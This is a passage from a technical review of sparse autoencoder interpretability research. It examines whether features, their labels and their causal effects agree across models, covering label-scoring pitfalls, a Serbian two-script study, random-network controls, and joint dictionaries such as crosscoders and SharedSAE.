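To look for lasting disagreements, Li selected eight pairs for which the layer and the output had disagreed in the same direction on four separate sets of images, then tested them on a fifth. Five of the pairs were in layer 6. On the fifth set, these five had layer errors between 0.26 and 0.33, and the later layers reduced the errors by 17–35%, which was enough to pass. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would need a reduction of more than half to pass.

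Only one of the eight disagreements held up clearly on the new images. The two features in this case, from layer 11 of DINOv2, had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45. They add nearly the same vectors to the layer, but the one layer that follows turns a small difference between them into a large one, which no measurement at the edited layer would have revealed.

Li recommends screening pairs with the layer error, which is much faster to compute, and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters. In layer 6, the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test took 1.08 seconds, not counting the steps they share.

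### From one encoder to two architectures

Li compared SAEs only within the same layer of the same vision encoder, so the pass rates are best read as an upper bound on what comparisons between different networks would give.

Another intervention is to replace a feature instead of removing it. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches features between layers of one language model, replaces each feature with its match, and measures the next-token loss. A small rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own, because replacing an unimportant feature would raise the loss little whatever took its place. The rise should be compared with the rise from removing the feature.

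To extend the output test to two architectures, researchers would need an output that both models share. Language models with the same tokenizer have one, because they assign probabilities to the same vocabulary. Pythia-160m and Mamba-130m share a tokenizer, and activation correlation could pair their features, so the output test would not need an alignment map. The layer error would need one, because $c$ compares directions from two different spaces. The shared space that Kim and colleagues built for models from the Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo families could provide this map.

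The test should also measure the direction and size of an effect separately. As with the layer error, the output error is $1 + R^2 - 2Rs$, where $s$ is the cosine between the two effects and $R$ is the ratio of their sizes. For the two "French" features, $s$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.04, so they push the output in the same direction, but one effect is only 4% the size of the other. We couldn't tell this from the output error alone, which is 0.92.

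Redundancy makes such cases likely. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that are active on only one token of the vocabulary, which makes them easy to compare across SAEs. Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of the 208 layer conditions tested, but the consequences depended strongly on the SAE family. The rest of the network did not make up for the removal of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features. With LlamaScope SAEs, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Two features can therefore respond to the same token and differ greatly in how much the model depends on them, and some of that difference may come from the SAEs.

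A convincing study would need the reference points Wang and colleagues used for activations, namely two SAEs on one model and two models that differ only in their seed. Shuffled pairs would provide the chance baseline. Training a single dictionary on both models, as *SharedSAE* does, would avoid the matching step but would not test whether separately learned features agree.

Nobody appears to have published such a test yet. Chen and colleagues came closest. They used their affine maps to transfer SAE features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and compared attribution scores before and after. They also had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and classed features active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

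Chen and colleagues also checked a few features with known roles. Two features in GPT-2 small write strongly into directions that have almost no direct effect on the output scores, and they still did so after the transfer. Another feature controls how much an attention head attends to the start of the text. Removing its contribution to the head's input reduced that attention in both models, but in GPT-2 medium the feature also had the opposite role.

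A fitted map placed these features in the larger model; the larger model's own SAE did not find them. They show that the larger model can use the direction in a similar way, but not that it learned the same feature. Both models also belong to the same family, and Chen and colleagues describe their general measure of transfer as purely correlational.

Similar representations may not work the same way in different models. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an experiment that translated one Pythia model's internal state into another's coordinates and inserted it while the second model was running. The two models' representations were highly similar by the usual measures, but the second model could not use the translated state. Replacing a whole state is much more drastic than removing one feature, so matched features could still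 have similar effects in both models.

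## Judging whether a feature keeps its meaning in another model

Much of the practical value of matching features is that researchers could reuse a feature's label in another model, provided the label stayed accurate there. Testing whether a feature keeps its meaning is harder than testing whether its direction or effect is similar, because the language model that writes the label may describe the feature badly, and the one that scores the label may accept a bad description.

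### How researchers write and score labels

Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, often about ten.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a language model that has not seen the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
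4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to carry out the last two steps. In simulation, the language model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This takes a lot of computation, so most studies now use detection or fuzzing. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

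Label scores can distinguish very different kinds of unit, such as SAE features and neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, then predict their activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher. But according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), label scores rarely differ significantly between types of SAE, even though those types differ greatly in how often their features recur across seeds.

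Because step 1 uses only the strongest activations, a label can easily be too broad. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that Neuronpedia labels as English negative contractions with "n't". When they tried new sentences, the feature was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Another feature's label included locks in multithreaded code but left it unclear whether ordinary locks counted. It was active on locks in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

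Their method has language models propose several labels, write text to test each one, and revise the labels using the measured activations. They compared the revised labels with Neuronpedia's on two scores. Predictive accuracy measures how well a label predicts activations on existing text, and generative accuracy measures how often new text written from the label activates the feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.52 for prediction and 0.12 for generation, while the revised labels scored 0.68 and 0.67. With only ten features per layer, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap suggests that a label can fit existing examples moderately well and still be unreliable for producing new ones.

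A label written this way also describes only what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* separately scores descriptions of a feature's effect on the output. On 100 features, its effect descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method.

### Four tests of a label in a second model

Researchers can test semantic preservation for a matched pair in at least four ways:

| Test | What goes in | What comes out |
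|---|---|---|
| Compare labels as text | One label for each feature, written separately | A rating of how similar the labels are |
| Transfer the label | Model A's label and model B's activations | A score for how well the label predicts B's feature |
| Label blind | Activating passages from both features, mixed together without their source | One label, and its score in each model |
| Check against annotations | Both features' activations on text in which people have marked concepts | A score for how well each feature picks out each concept |

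An invented example shows how these tests can make two different features look like a match. A million words of text include 10,000 words from legal documents. A feature in model A is active on 300 of these, all in the names of courts. Its supposed match in model B is active on 500, all in contract clauses. The two features are never active together. But the passages that activate each one most strongly are obviously legal, and the labelling model gives both the label "legal language".

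Suppose a feature in model A and a feature in model B are both labelled "legal language", but B's feature is active on only 5% of legal words, so the label describes it poorly. Comparing the labels as text still gives perfect agreement. Testing A's label on B's feature can also give a perfect score. Say a judge uses the label to tell ten passages that activate B's feature from ten random ones. Since 1% of the text is legal, there is about a 90% chance that none of the random passages is, and the judge then gets all 20 right. Drawing the ten inactive passages from other legal text fixes this, because the judge would call all 20 passages legal and score 50%, which is chance.

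Blind labelling removes one source of bias, because the labelling model isn't shown which model each passage came from. But a single label has to cover the whole mixture, so it tends to be vague. For example, a mixture of court names and contract clauses could be labelled "legal language". Asking a language model to sort the mixed passages into two groups would be more informative. If its groups match the two features much better than chance, the features differ in meaning, even if one label covers both. *SharedSAE* pools examples in a similar way to write one label for each feature of a joint dictionary.

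Annotations that mark court names and contract clauses separately would show that the two features differ. If people had marked only whole documents as legal, both features would look like partial detectors of the same concept, because both are active only in legal text.

All four tests also need a chance baseline. If randomly paired features pass a test 30% of the time because many labels are vague, a pass rate of 40% for matched features is weak evidence of shared meaning.

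### When similar features get different labels

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) gives an example of the first test. It matched features from two SAEs on Pythia-160m by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. GPT-4.1 then labelled each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, and rated the similarity of each pair of labels from 1 to 10. Among the 25 pairs listed, the five with the least similar directions got ratings of 2 or 3, and the five with the most similar directions got 9 or 10. In one of the most similar pairs, both labels mention the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags.

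This supports the use of cosines, but the list is short and has no ratings for shuffled pairs. Some of the intermediate cases are also hard to interpret. In one pair rated 5, one feature's label describes diseases, particularly cancer, while its match's label describes scientific terms for important issues. The rating alone doesn't show whether the features differ or whether GPT-4.1 described the same feature at two levels of detail.

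Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, provide evidence that descriptions can vary this much even when the features activate very similarly. They correlated the activations of SAE features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens, and compared the labels that GPT-3.5 had written for them on Neuronpedia. In one chain of features across six layers, each feature has a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the next. Their labels include "instances of the word 'panic'", "words related to feelings of fear or distress" and "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Someone reading only the labels might conclude that the feature's meaning had changed.

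The opposite error also occurs in their data. Two features with a correlation of only 0.21 have the labels "technology-related terms and concepts" and "terms related to digital technologies, tools, and platforms". This is a real example like the "legal language" pair. However, GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, was a weak labeller, and newer models probably write more specific ones.

Comparing labels as text is therefore the least reliable of the four tests. Transferring a label is better because it checks the label against the second model's activations, as long as the inactive passages are hard enough to distinguish from the active ones.

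### Why annotations settle so little

Annotations written by people are attractive as an independent standard because they don't depend on a labelling model. Their main limitation is that they cover few features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs with 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Even if a dataset marked 50 concepts and ten features matched each one, the annotations would cover less than 1% of the features in an SAE of that size.

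The features that annotations cover aren't a representative sample either. People annotate concepts they already have words for and that are common enough to be worth marking, such as sentiment or parts of speech. Common features are also the most likely to recur in another model, so agreement on annotated concepts probably overstates agreement in general. The keyword groups that Lan and colleagues used for their semantic subspaces have the same limitation.

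Annotations can also be too coarse to distinguish a good feature from an arbitrary one. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and restricted ones, in which they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values or kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points. When they used individual features to detect annotated concepts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Doing well on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model learned.

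Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. The other metrics varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed, so a small difference between two models on one of them may be no larger than the difference between two runs on one model.

### One language in two scripts

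A label can fail even in its own model, which the tests above mostly treat as the easy case. Karne (2026) showed this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* by changing the form of the input while keeping its meaning fixed.

Serbian is well suited to this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything. The two versions of a sentence therefore have the same words and meaning. Karne took 300 sentences from a translation benchmark in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets, and added a reworded version of each. Native speakers corrected rewordings that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. As a baseline, Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

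The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. An English sentence and a reworded Russian version shared 39% of their combined active features on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Versions of a Serbian sentence that differed only in script shared 73%. Many features therefore respond to content across languages, so it is reasonable to label them by content.

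To test individual labels, Karne proceeded as follows:

1. Select every feature that is active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version. These share no script, language or wording, so the feature probably responds to something in the content.
2. Get the feature's label from Neuronpedia, and keep it only if a language model classifies it as describing content rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language.
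3. Check whether the feature is also active on other versions of the same sentence. If it isn't, count a miss.

The table gives the percentage of misses at the four layers with labels, out of 62. The English and Russian columns give the results when a sentence is only reworded within a language.

| Layer | English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
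| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed the same meaning in Serbian about four times as often as in reworded English, averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A reader could not tell this from the label. The results were almost the same with labels from Claude Sonnet as with labels from Gemini Flash Lite.

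The fourfold figure probably overstates the effect of language. Karne selected features because they were active on the English and Russian sentences, which gave rewordings in those languages an advantage, so Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither form of Serbian was used to select features. Cyrillic misses were 1.35 times as common as Latin ones at layer 53 (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), but there was no clear difference at layer 16.

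Both patterns also appeared in smaller models. In the deepest layer tested, features missed 10.0% of English rewordings and 32.6% of Serbian versions in the 12B model, and 5.9% and 53.8% in the 1B model.

The growth in Serbian misses with depth needs some caution, because at layer 16 the selected features were also active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53. Features that are active on almost anything will rarely miss in any language, which could hide a Serbian problem in the earlier layers. But this difference in activity can't explain why misses on English rewordings became rarer with depth while Serbian misses became more common.

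Karne suggests that the failures reflect how much training data there is for each language and script. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in recent crawls, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and people write Serbian more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, although the study doesn't measure Gemma's own training data. Tokenisation is another possible cause, since the tokenizer splits a Serbian word into an average of 2.26 tokens in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts shared, but this check covered all active features, not just the misses.

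Also, a miss means only that the feature was inactive at the last token. It could have been active earlier in the sentence, or a related feature could have been active instead. The results therefore concern the reliability of individual labelled features and don't show that the model failed to understand the Serbian sentence.

### Unreliable labels and unstable meanings

Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the feature missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners.

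These cases can involve an unreliable label, an unstable meaning, or both. A label is unreliable if it describes its feature badly in the feature's own model, or if another labeller or set of examples would have produced a quite different label. A meaning is unstable if the feature responds differently to inputs with the same content, regardless of its label. Every miss in Karne's study shows some instability, because the response changed although the content stayed the same. In roughly four in ten of the hand-checked cases, the label was also unreliable, since it didn't explain why the feature had been active on the English sentence. The "panic" features in GPT-2 have unreliable labels but not unstable meanings, because their labels change from layer to layer while their activations hardly change.

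Activations on controlled inputs can help to tell the faults apart:

| Activations of the two features | Labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | At least one label is unreliable |
| Different | Similar | The labels are too vague or leave out a limit |
| Different | Different | The features differ in meaning, or the match is wrong |

Before comparing models, researchers should also measure how much labels vary for a single feature. They can split the text in half, label the feature separately from each half, and run the same test on the two labels. If the two labels agree only 70% of the time, then 70% agreement between matched features in different models isn't evidence that their meanings differ. Han and colleagues report that different language models often give divergent explanations of the same feature, so agreement between labels for a single feature could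 be well below 100%.

### Comparing models with different training data

Karne's results suggest that matched features could agree wherever both models had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose two models each have a feature for political leaders, but only the first was trained on much Serbian text. The label "political leaders" may be accurate for both features on English text but only for the first model's feature on Serbian text.

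An ordinary sample of text would hardly reveal this. If Serbian makes up 0.25% of the sample and mentions of political leaders are equally common in every language, a feature that missed every Serbian mention would still detect 99.75% of all mentions. The same applies to programming languages, dialects and specialised subjects that one model saw more often than the other. A better test would use equal numbers of examples from each kind of input and report a separate score for each. It would also include rewordings within a single language, because the features in Karne's main study missed 7–17% of these even when the model, language and script stayed the same.

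The text used for labelling also affects the labels. If researchers take a feature's strongest examples from each model's own training data, the same feature may be labelled "court names" in one model and "Serbian court names" in the other. Researchers should run both models on the same text, which should include material that is common in the training data of each.

### Labels on networks that have learned nothing

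A label that holds in two models may also reflect the text both were given rather than anything they learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia transformers, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights they had randomised in several ways. One version was the model before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) as well or kept them as trained.

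Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

This control suggests that labels can come from token identity alone. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as features came to depend less on particular words, but most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Labels such as "the word 'span'" are easy to write and score, and describing something more abstract doesn't earn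 a higher score.

Critics made much the same point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply noted that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features but few others that made sense. Another said the result was valid but partly due to the labelling method. A third commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

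The replies explain the result more than they contradict it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more there. Later studies support this. Gerasimov and colleagues got high detection scores for SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, although those features did not recur across seeds. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with partly random directions had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, though each figure comes from a single training run.

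A pair of features that share the label "the word 'span'" needs a further control before it counts as evidence of weak universality, because any two networks that receive the same tokens could have such a pair, trained or not. Researchers can repeat the whole comparison after randomising one model's weights. Any labels that still transfer can't count as evidence that the models learned the same thing. Researchers can also report results separately for single-token features and for features that respond to many different words.

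### What a different architecture adds

Different tokenizers make it harder to compare a feature's meaning across models, because some features respond to fragments of words. One of the labels in *Position* describes pieces of longer words that contain "wor". If a model's tokenizer never produces such a piece, the label cannot apply there, even if both models treat the full words alike. Fuzzing is particularly sensitive to this because it tests whether the right token is marked. In Karne's study, the English sentences averaged 26 tokens and the Cyrillic Serbian ones 45, for about the same number of words. Two tokenizers can differ in a similar way on the same text. Scoring whole words or sentences avoids many of these mismatches.

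Features in image models are active on patches of a photograph, while features in language models are active on words. Researchers can compare them on captioned images by checking whether each feature is active anywhere in the image or its caption. But a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. A feature for wooden panelling might be active on most pictures of courtrooms, and its best match in a language model could be a feature for the word "court". If researchers checked only whole images and captions, the label "courtrooms" would look accurate for both. Photographs of panelled dining rooms would reveal the difference, because the panelling feature would be active on them and the "court" feature would not be active on their captions.

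Layer depth changes how specific a feature is. Balcells and colleagues found a feature in an early layer of GPT-2 small that responds to the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related feature two layers later that mainly responds to evidence in court. If a comparison pairs an early layer of one model with a later layer of another, a label may fail in the second model even though both models contain both features. This risk is common because, at a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features in GPT-2 small had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and the share rose to about 80% in later layers. A fair test therefore requires searching several layers of the second model before recording a failure.

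Models can also divide a concept differently. Suppose a third model has a single feature that covers both halves of the invented legal pair, active on the 300 words in court names and the 500 in contract clauses. Its label, "court names and contract clauses", applies to all 800 words, but model A's feature is active on only 38% of them. A's correct label, "court names", likewise covers only 38% of the words that activate the third model's feature. The first label is too broad for the other model and the second is too narrow, although each is correct in its own. Scoring in both directions reveals this, while a single average score would show only two mediocre matches. Researchers can then test the broad label against A's feature combined with any others in A that cover contract clauses. If the label fits the combined group, the models share the concept and differ only in how many features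 they use for it.

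## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

So far, researchers have mostly trained a separate dictionary for each model and then looked for matching features. They can instead train one dictionary on several models, so that feature 500 should be the same feature in all of them. This removes the matching step, and one label for feature 500 could serve every model. But it also changes how to interpret agreement between models, because the training itself encourages that agreement.

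### Crosscoders, universal SAEs and SPARC

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads from and writes to several layers or several models. For two models A and B, it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^B,$$

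where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the models' vectors for the same text. Both models contribute to one list of activations, so there is nothing to correlate between them. Only the decoder directions can differ. If a feature's decoder direction is long in A and has almost no length in B, the feature is exclusive to A. Lindsey and colleagues remark that a crosscoder "bakes in" during training the grouping of similar features that researchers would otherwise do afterwards. They were writing about layers, but the same is true of models.

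Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces a code for the images, and every decoder is trained to rebuild its own model's vectors from that code. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier). More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, but on average, when a feature was active on an image patch in one model, it was active on that patch in all three only 27–34% of the time.

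Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model and matched its features one-to-one with the joint ones. The share of joint features that had a match with a cosine above 0.5 was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. They conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. Ordinary variation between SAEs could explain part of the gap, since Brzozowski and Chung found that matched features from two SAEs on the same image model had an average cosine of only 0.57.

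*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses the same active features for DINO, CLIP's image model and CLIP's text model. Each model has its own encoder, which scores all 8,192 features. SPARC adds up the three sets of scores and keeps the features with the highest totals. A second training term, cross-reconstruction, penalizes errors in rebuilding each model's vector from another model's activations.

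To compare meanings, they took the 50 test images that activated a feature most strongly in each model, counted the human labels on those images, and measured how much the counts overlapped. A score of 1 means identical counts.

| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint choice of features | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Separate choice | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A universal SAE scored 0.22 on the same test. Most of SPARC's advantage therefore comes from the joint choice, which could produce a high score on its own. If a feature can be active on only 60 images, the same 60 in every model, then any two lists of 50 active images must share at least 40. The human labels would then largely agree regardless of what the encoders had learned.

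### How SharedSAE works

*SharedSAE* extends this approach to four language models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The shared dictionary has 32,768 features, and 128 are active at a time. The team trained it on 3.9 million positions in English educational web text, using vectors from about 85% of the way through each model. Training works as follows:

1. Split the text into windows that contain the same characters in all four models' tokens, and take each model's vector at the last token of the window.
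2. Pass each vector through that model's own encoder to get a list of 32,768 activations.
3. Divide each list by its length, add the four lists, and keep the 128 features with the highest totals. In a random half of cases, let a single model choose the 128 features for all four.
4. Use each model's own decoder to rebuild its vector from its activations on the chosen features.
5. Rebuild each model's vector again from each of the other models' activations, after rescaling them to the right overall size.

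Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}), \qquad E(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The first sum covers step 4 and the second covers the 12 ordered pairs of models in step 5.

Aligning the tokens was easy on this text. In 93% of windows, each model had a single token, and the retained positions covered 91–93% of each model's tokens. The few failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer, where some tokenizers split individual characters.

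Step 3 divides by vector length because typical lengths differ about a thousandfold between the models. Suppose one model gives three features activations of 600, 800 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If only two features can be active, adding the raw numbers selects the first two, and the second model has no influence. Dividing each model's activations by their vector length before adding gives totals of 0.6, 1.4 and 0.8, which selects the second and third features. When the team left out this division in an early version, Gemma supplied 93% of the total.

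A shared dictionary is almost as accurate as separate ones. With features selected separately for each model, it explained 0.80 of the variance on average, compared with 0.83 for SAEs trained on one model each.

### Activations, labels and effects of the same features

The team tested this dictionary in several ways, so we can compare the results. In the activation tests, 128 features were selected for each model independently. On average, 59 of the features selected for a piece of text were the same across all four models, compared with about 3 when the features were shuffled among others of similar frequency. The median correlation between two models' activations was about 0.79, which is 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards, even though that comparison paired every feature with its best match.

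Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median of 0.77 by the same matching method. The shared features therefore agree across four models about as well as separately learned features agree within one. The *SharedSAE* paper says that the shared dictionary exceeds what matching can achieve within a single model, but the difference is tiny and was measured on one pair of seeds. The two Qwen3 SAEs reached 0.87 among features that were each other's best match.

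The evidence on labels covers far fewer features. A language model labelled 100 features using text that activated them strongly across the four models, and the team scored each label separately in every model. The main score, clarity, measures how specific and unambiguous a label is. The transfer test included only the 17% of labels that reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. Their clarity averaged 0.98 in the models where they reached 0.9, and 0.85 across all four models.

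The 17% is therefore the share of labels that entered the test. We can estimate the share that passed from another result. Each label has one clarity score per model, and 10.6% of all these scores reached 0.9. A label that entered the test therefore reached 0.9 in about $4 \times 10.6 / 17.2 \approx 2.5$ of the four models, including the one where it qualified. So a label that reached 0.9 in one model had roughly an even chance of reaching it in another. Its clarity in the other models averaged about 0.64.

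The low admission rate is probably a problem with automatic labelling rather than with sharing, because only 4–10% of labels for the single-model SAEs reached 0.9.

In a second labelling test, the team wrote a separate label for each model's version of 90 features, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of them. This looks much better than the first test's result, but the team had picked most of these features partly for their high correlations between models. If a feature is most active on the same passages in every model, the labeller sees nearly the same examples four times.

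The features' effects agreed less across models than their labels did. The team calculated an input score for each feature, which measures how well the feature captures patterns in the text, and an output score, which measures its influence on what the model produces. Across pairs of models, the correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. These tests are indirect, since two features could have equally high output scores and promote completely different words.

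A more direct test added a feature's decoder direction to each model's vectors and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. The 0.19 figure probably understates the agreement, because a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

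The team also steered the models with 12 features, adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. At a moderate strength, steering raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 30–42 percentage points, but made the writing less coherent. Random features at the same strength changed that share by at most 4 points. Features for broad topics, such as rock layers, worked in several models, while those for month names and citation years never did.

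The paper concludes that semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence. Two models can associate a feature with the same kind of text but use it differently to predict the next word, as with the two "French" features in the earlier invented example. Removing the feature with the same number from each model and calculating Li's output error would test functional equivalence more strictly.

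### Is the agreement built in?

The main objection to joint dictionaries is that their training rewards agreement, so high agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the models are alike. Choosing the active features jointly makes each feature active on the same text in every model, and cross-reconstruction rewards activations that another model's decoder can use. In an early version of *SharedSAE*, removing cross-reconstruction lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

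One reply is to let each model choose its features alone after training. The table gives median correlations between models, with the team's own training runs of the two older methods:

| Dictionary | Models choose together | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

SPARC's result shows that the objection is serious, because its almost perfect agreement falls to zero when features are selected separately for each model. But the zero is somewhat misleading, because it comes from thousands of features that Gemma doesn't use and the other models rarely use. With separate selection, Gemma uses only about 7,700 of SPARC's features, and on these its correlations with the other three models are still 0.74–0.77.

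A fairer comparison takes the same number of frequently used features from each system and counts how many of a feature's 50 strongest positions two models share. SharedSAE still leads, but by a much smaller margin, with a median of 33 compared with 28 for the universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for separate SAEs.

So the joint choice alone doesn't explain SharedSAE's agreement. Training could still explain it, because in half of the cases during training, one model chose the features for all four, which is also the test condition.

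The harder problem is that an encoder can learn to detect something its model doesn't use. Suppose model A has a feature for French and model B doesn't, but some weighted sum of B's coordinates is higher on French text. Joint training will fit B's encoder to that weighted sum. The shared feature will then have highly correlated activations and the same accurate label in both models, even though an SAE trained on B alone might never find it and B's later layers might not use it. Like a good linear map, this agreement supports the claim that the information in one model can be recovered from the other.

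This problem affects the angles between decoder directions less, because the loss never compares them across models. For features that all four models use, the decoder directions had an RSA score of 0.31, against 0.00 for shuffled pairs, and an SVCCA score of 0.34, against 0.17. This is better evidence that the models arrange the features in similar ways, but the agreement is much weaker than for activations.

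Another test swaps whole codes between models. The team encoded text with one model, used that code to rebuild a second model's vector, and let the second model continue. Next-token prediction scored 0.94 on average, on a scale where 0 is the damage from using the average vector and 1 is no damage. Rebuilding the vector from the second model's own code scored 0.95–0.97, so the second model can use almost all of the translated information. But this test doesn't show that each feature has the same role in both models, and the swap happens late in the network, where relatively little computation remains.

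### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

A stronger reply is to test a model that had no influence on the dictionary. *SharedSAE* trained a dictionary on three of the four models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the fourth. It repeated this with each model left out. When features were selected using each new model alone, the median correlation between the new and original models was 0.79, the same as in the jointly trained dictionary. The new models' explained variance was 98% of what their own SAEs achieved.

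Models released later also fitted. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three-quarters of its layers, reached 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, slightly exceeded its own SAE.

This counters the objection that the features were a compromise to suit every model tested. The new model can't affect which features the original models use or when those features are active, but its vectors still contain the information needed to reproduce them.

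But only the original models' part of the dictionary is frozen. A new model with vectors of 2,048 numbers adds about 134 million adjustable weights, and training fits them to the features already learned from the original models. The encoder can therefore detect French in a new model even if that model doesn't use the information. The result is good evidence that the models share information, but weaker evidence that the new model would have learned the same features by itself. Given the results of Heap and colleagues, a useful control would be to attach a model with random weights and see which features still transfer.

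Kim and colleagues tested the same idea without a sparse dictionary. They call their shared space a Universal Activation Bus. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, which work with two small networks that all the models share. After training on four models, they froze what they had trained and fitted only two new adapters for OLMo-2-7B.

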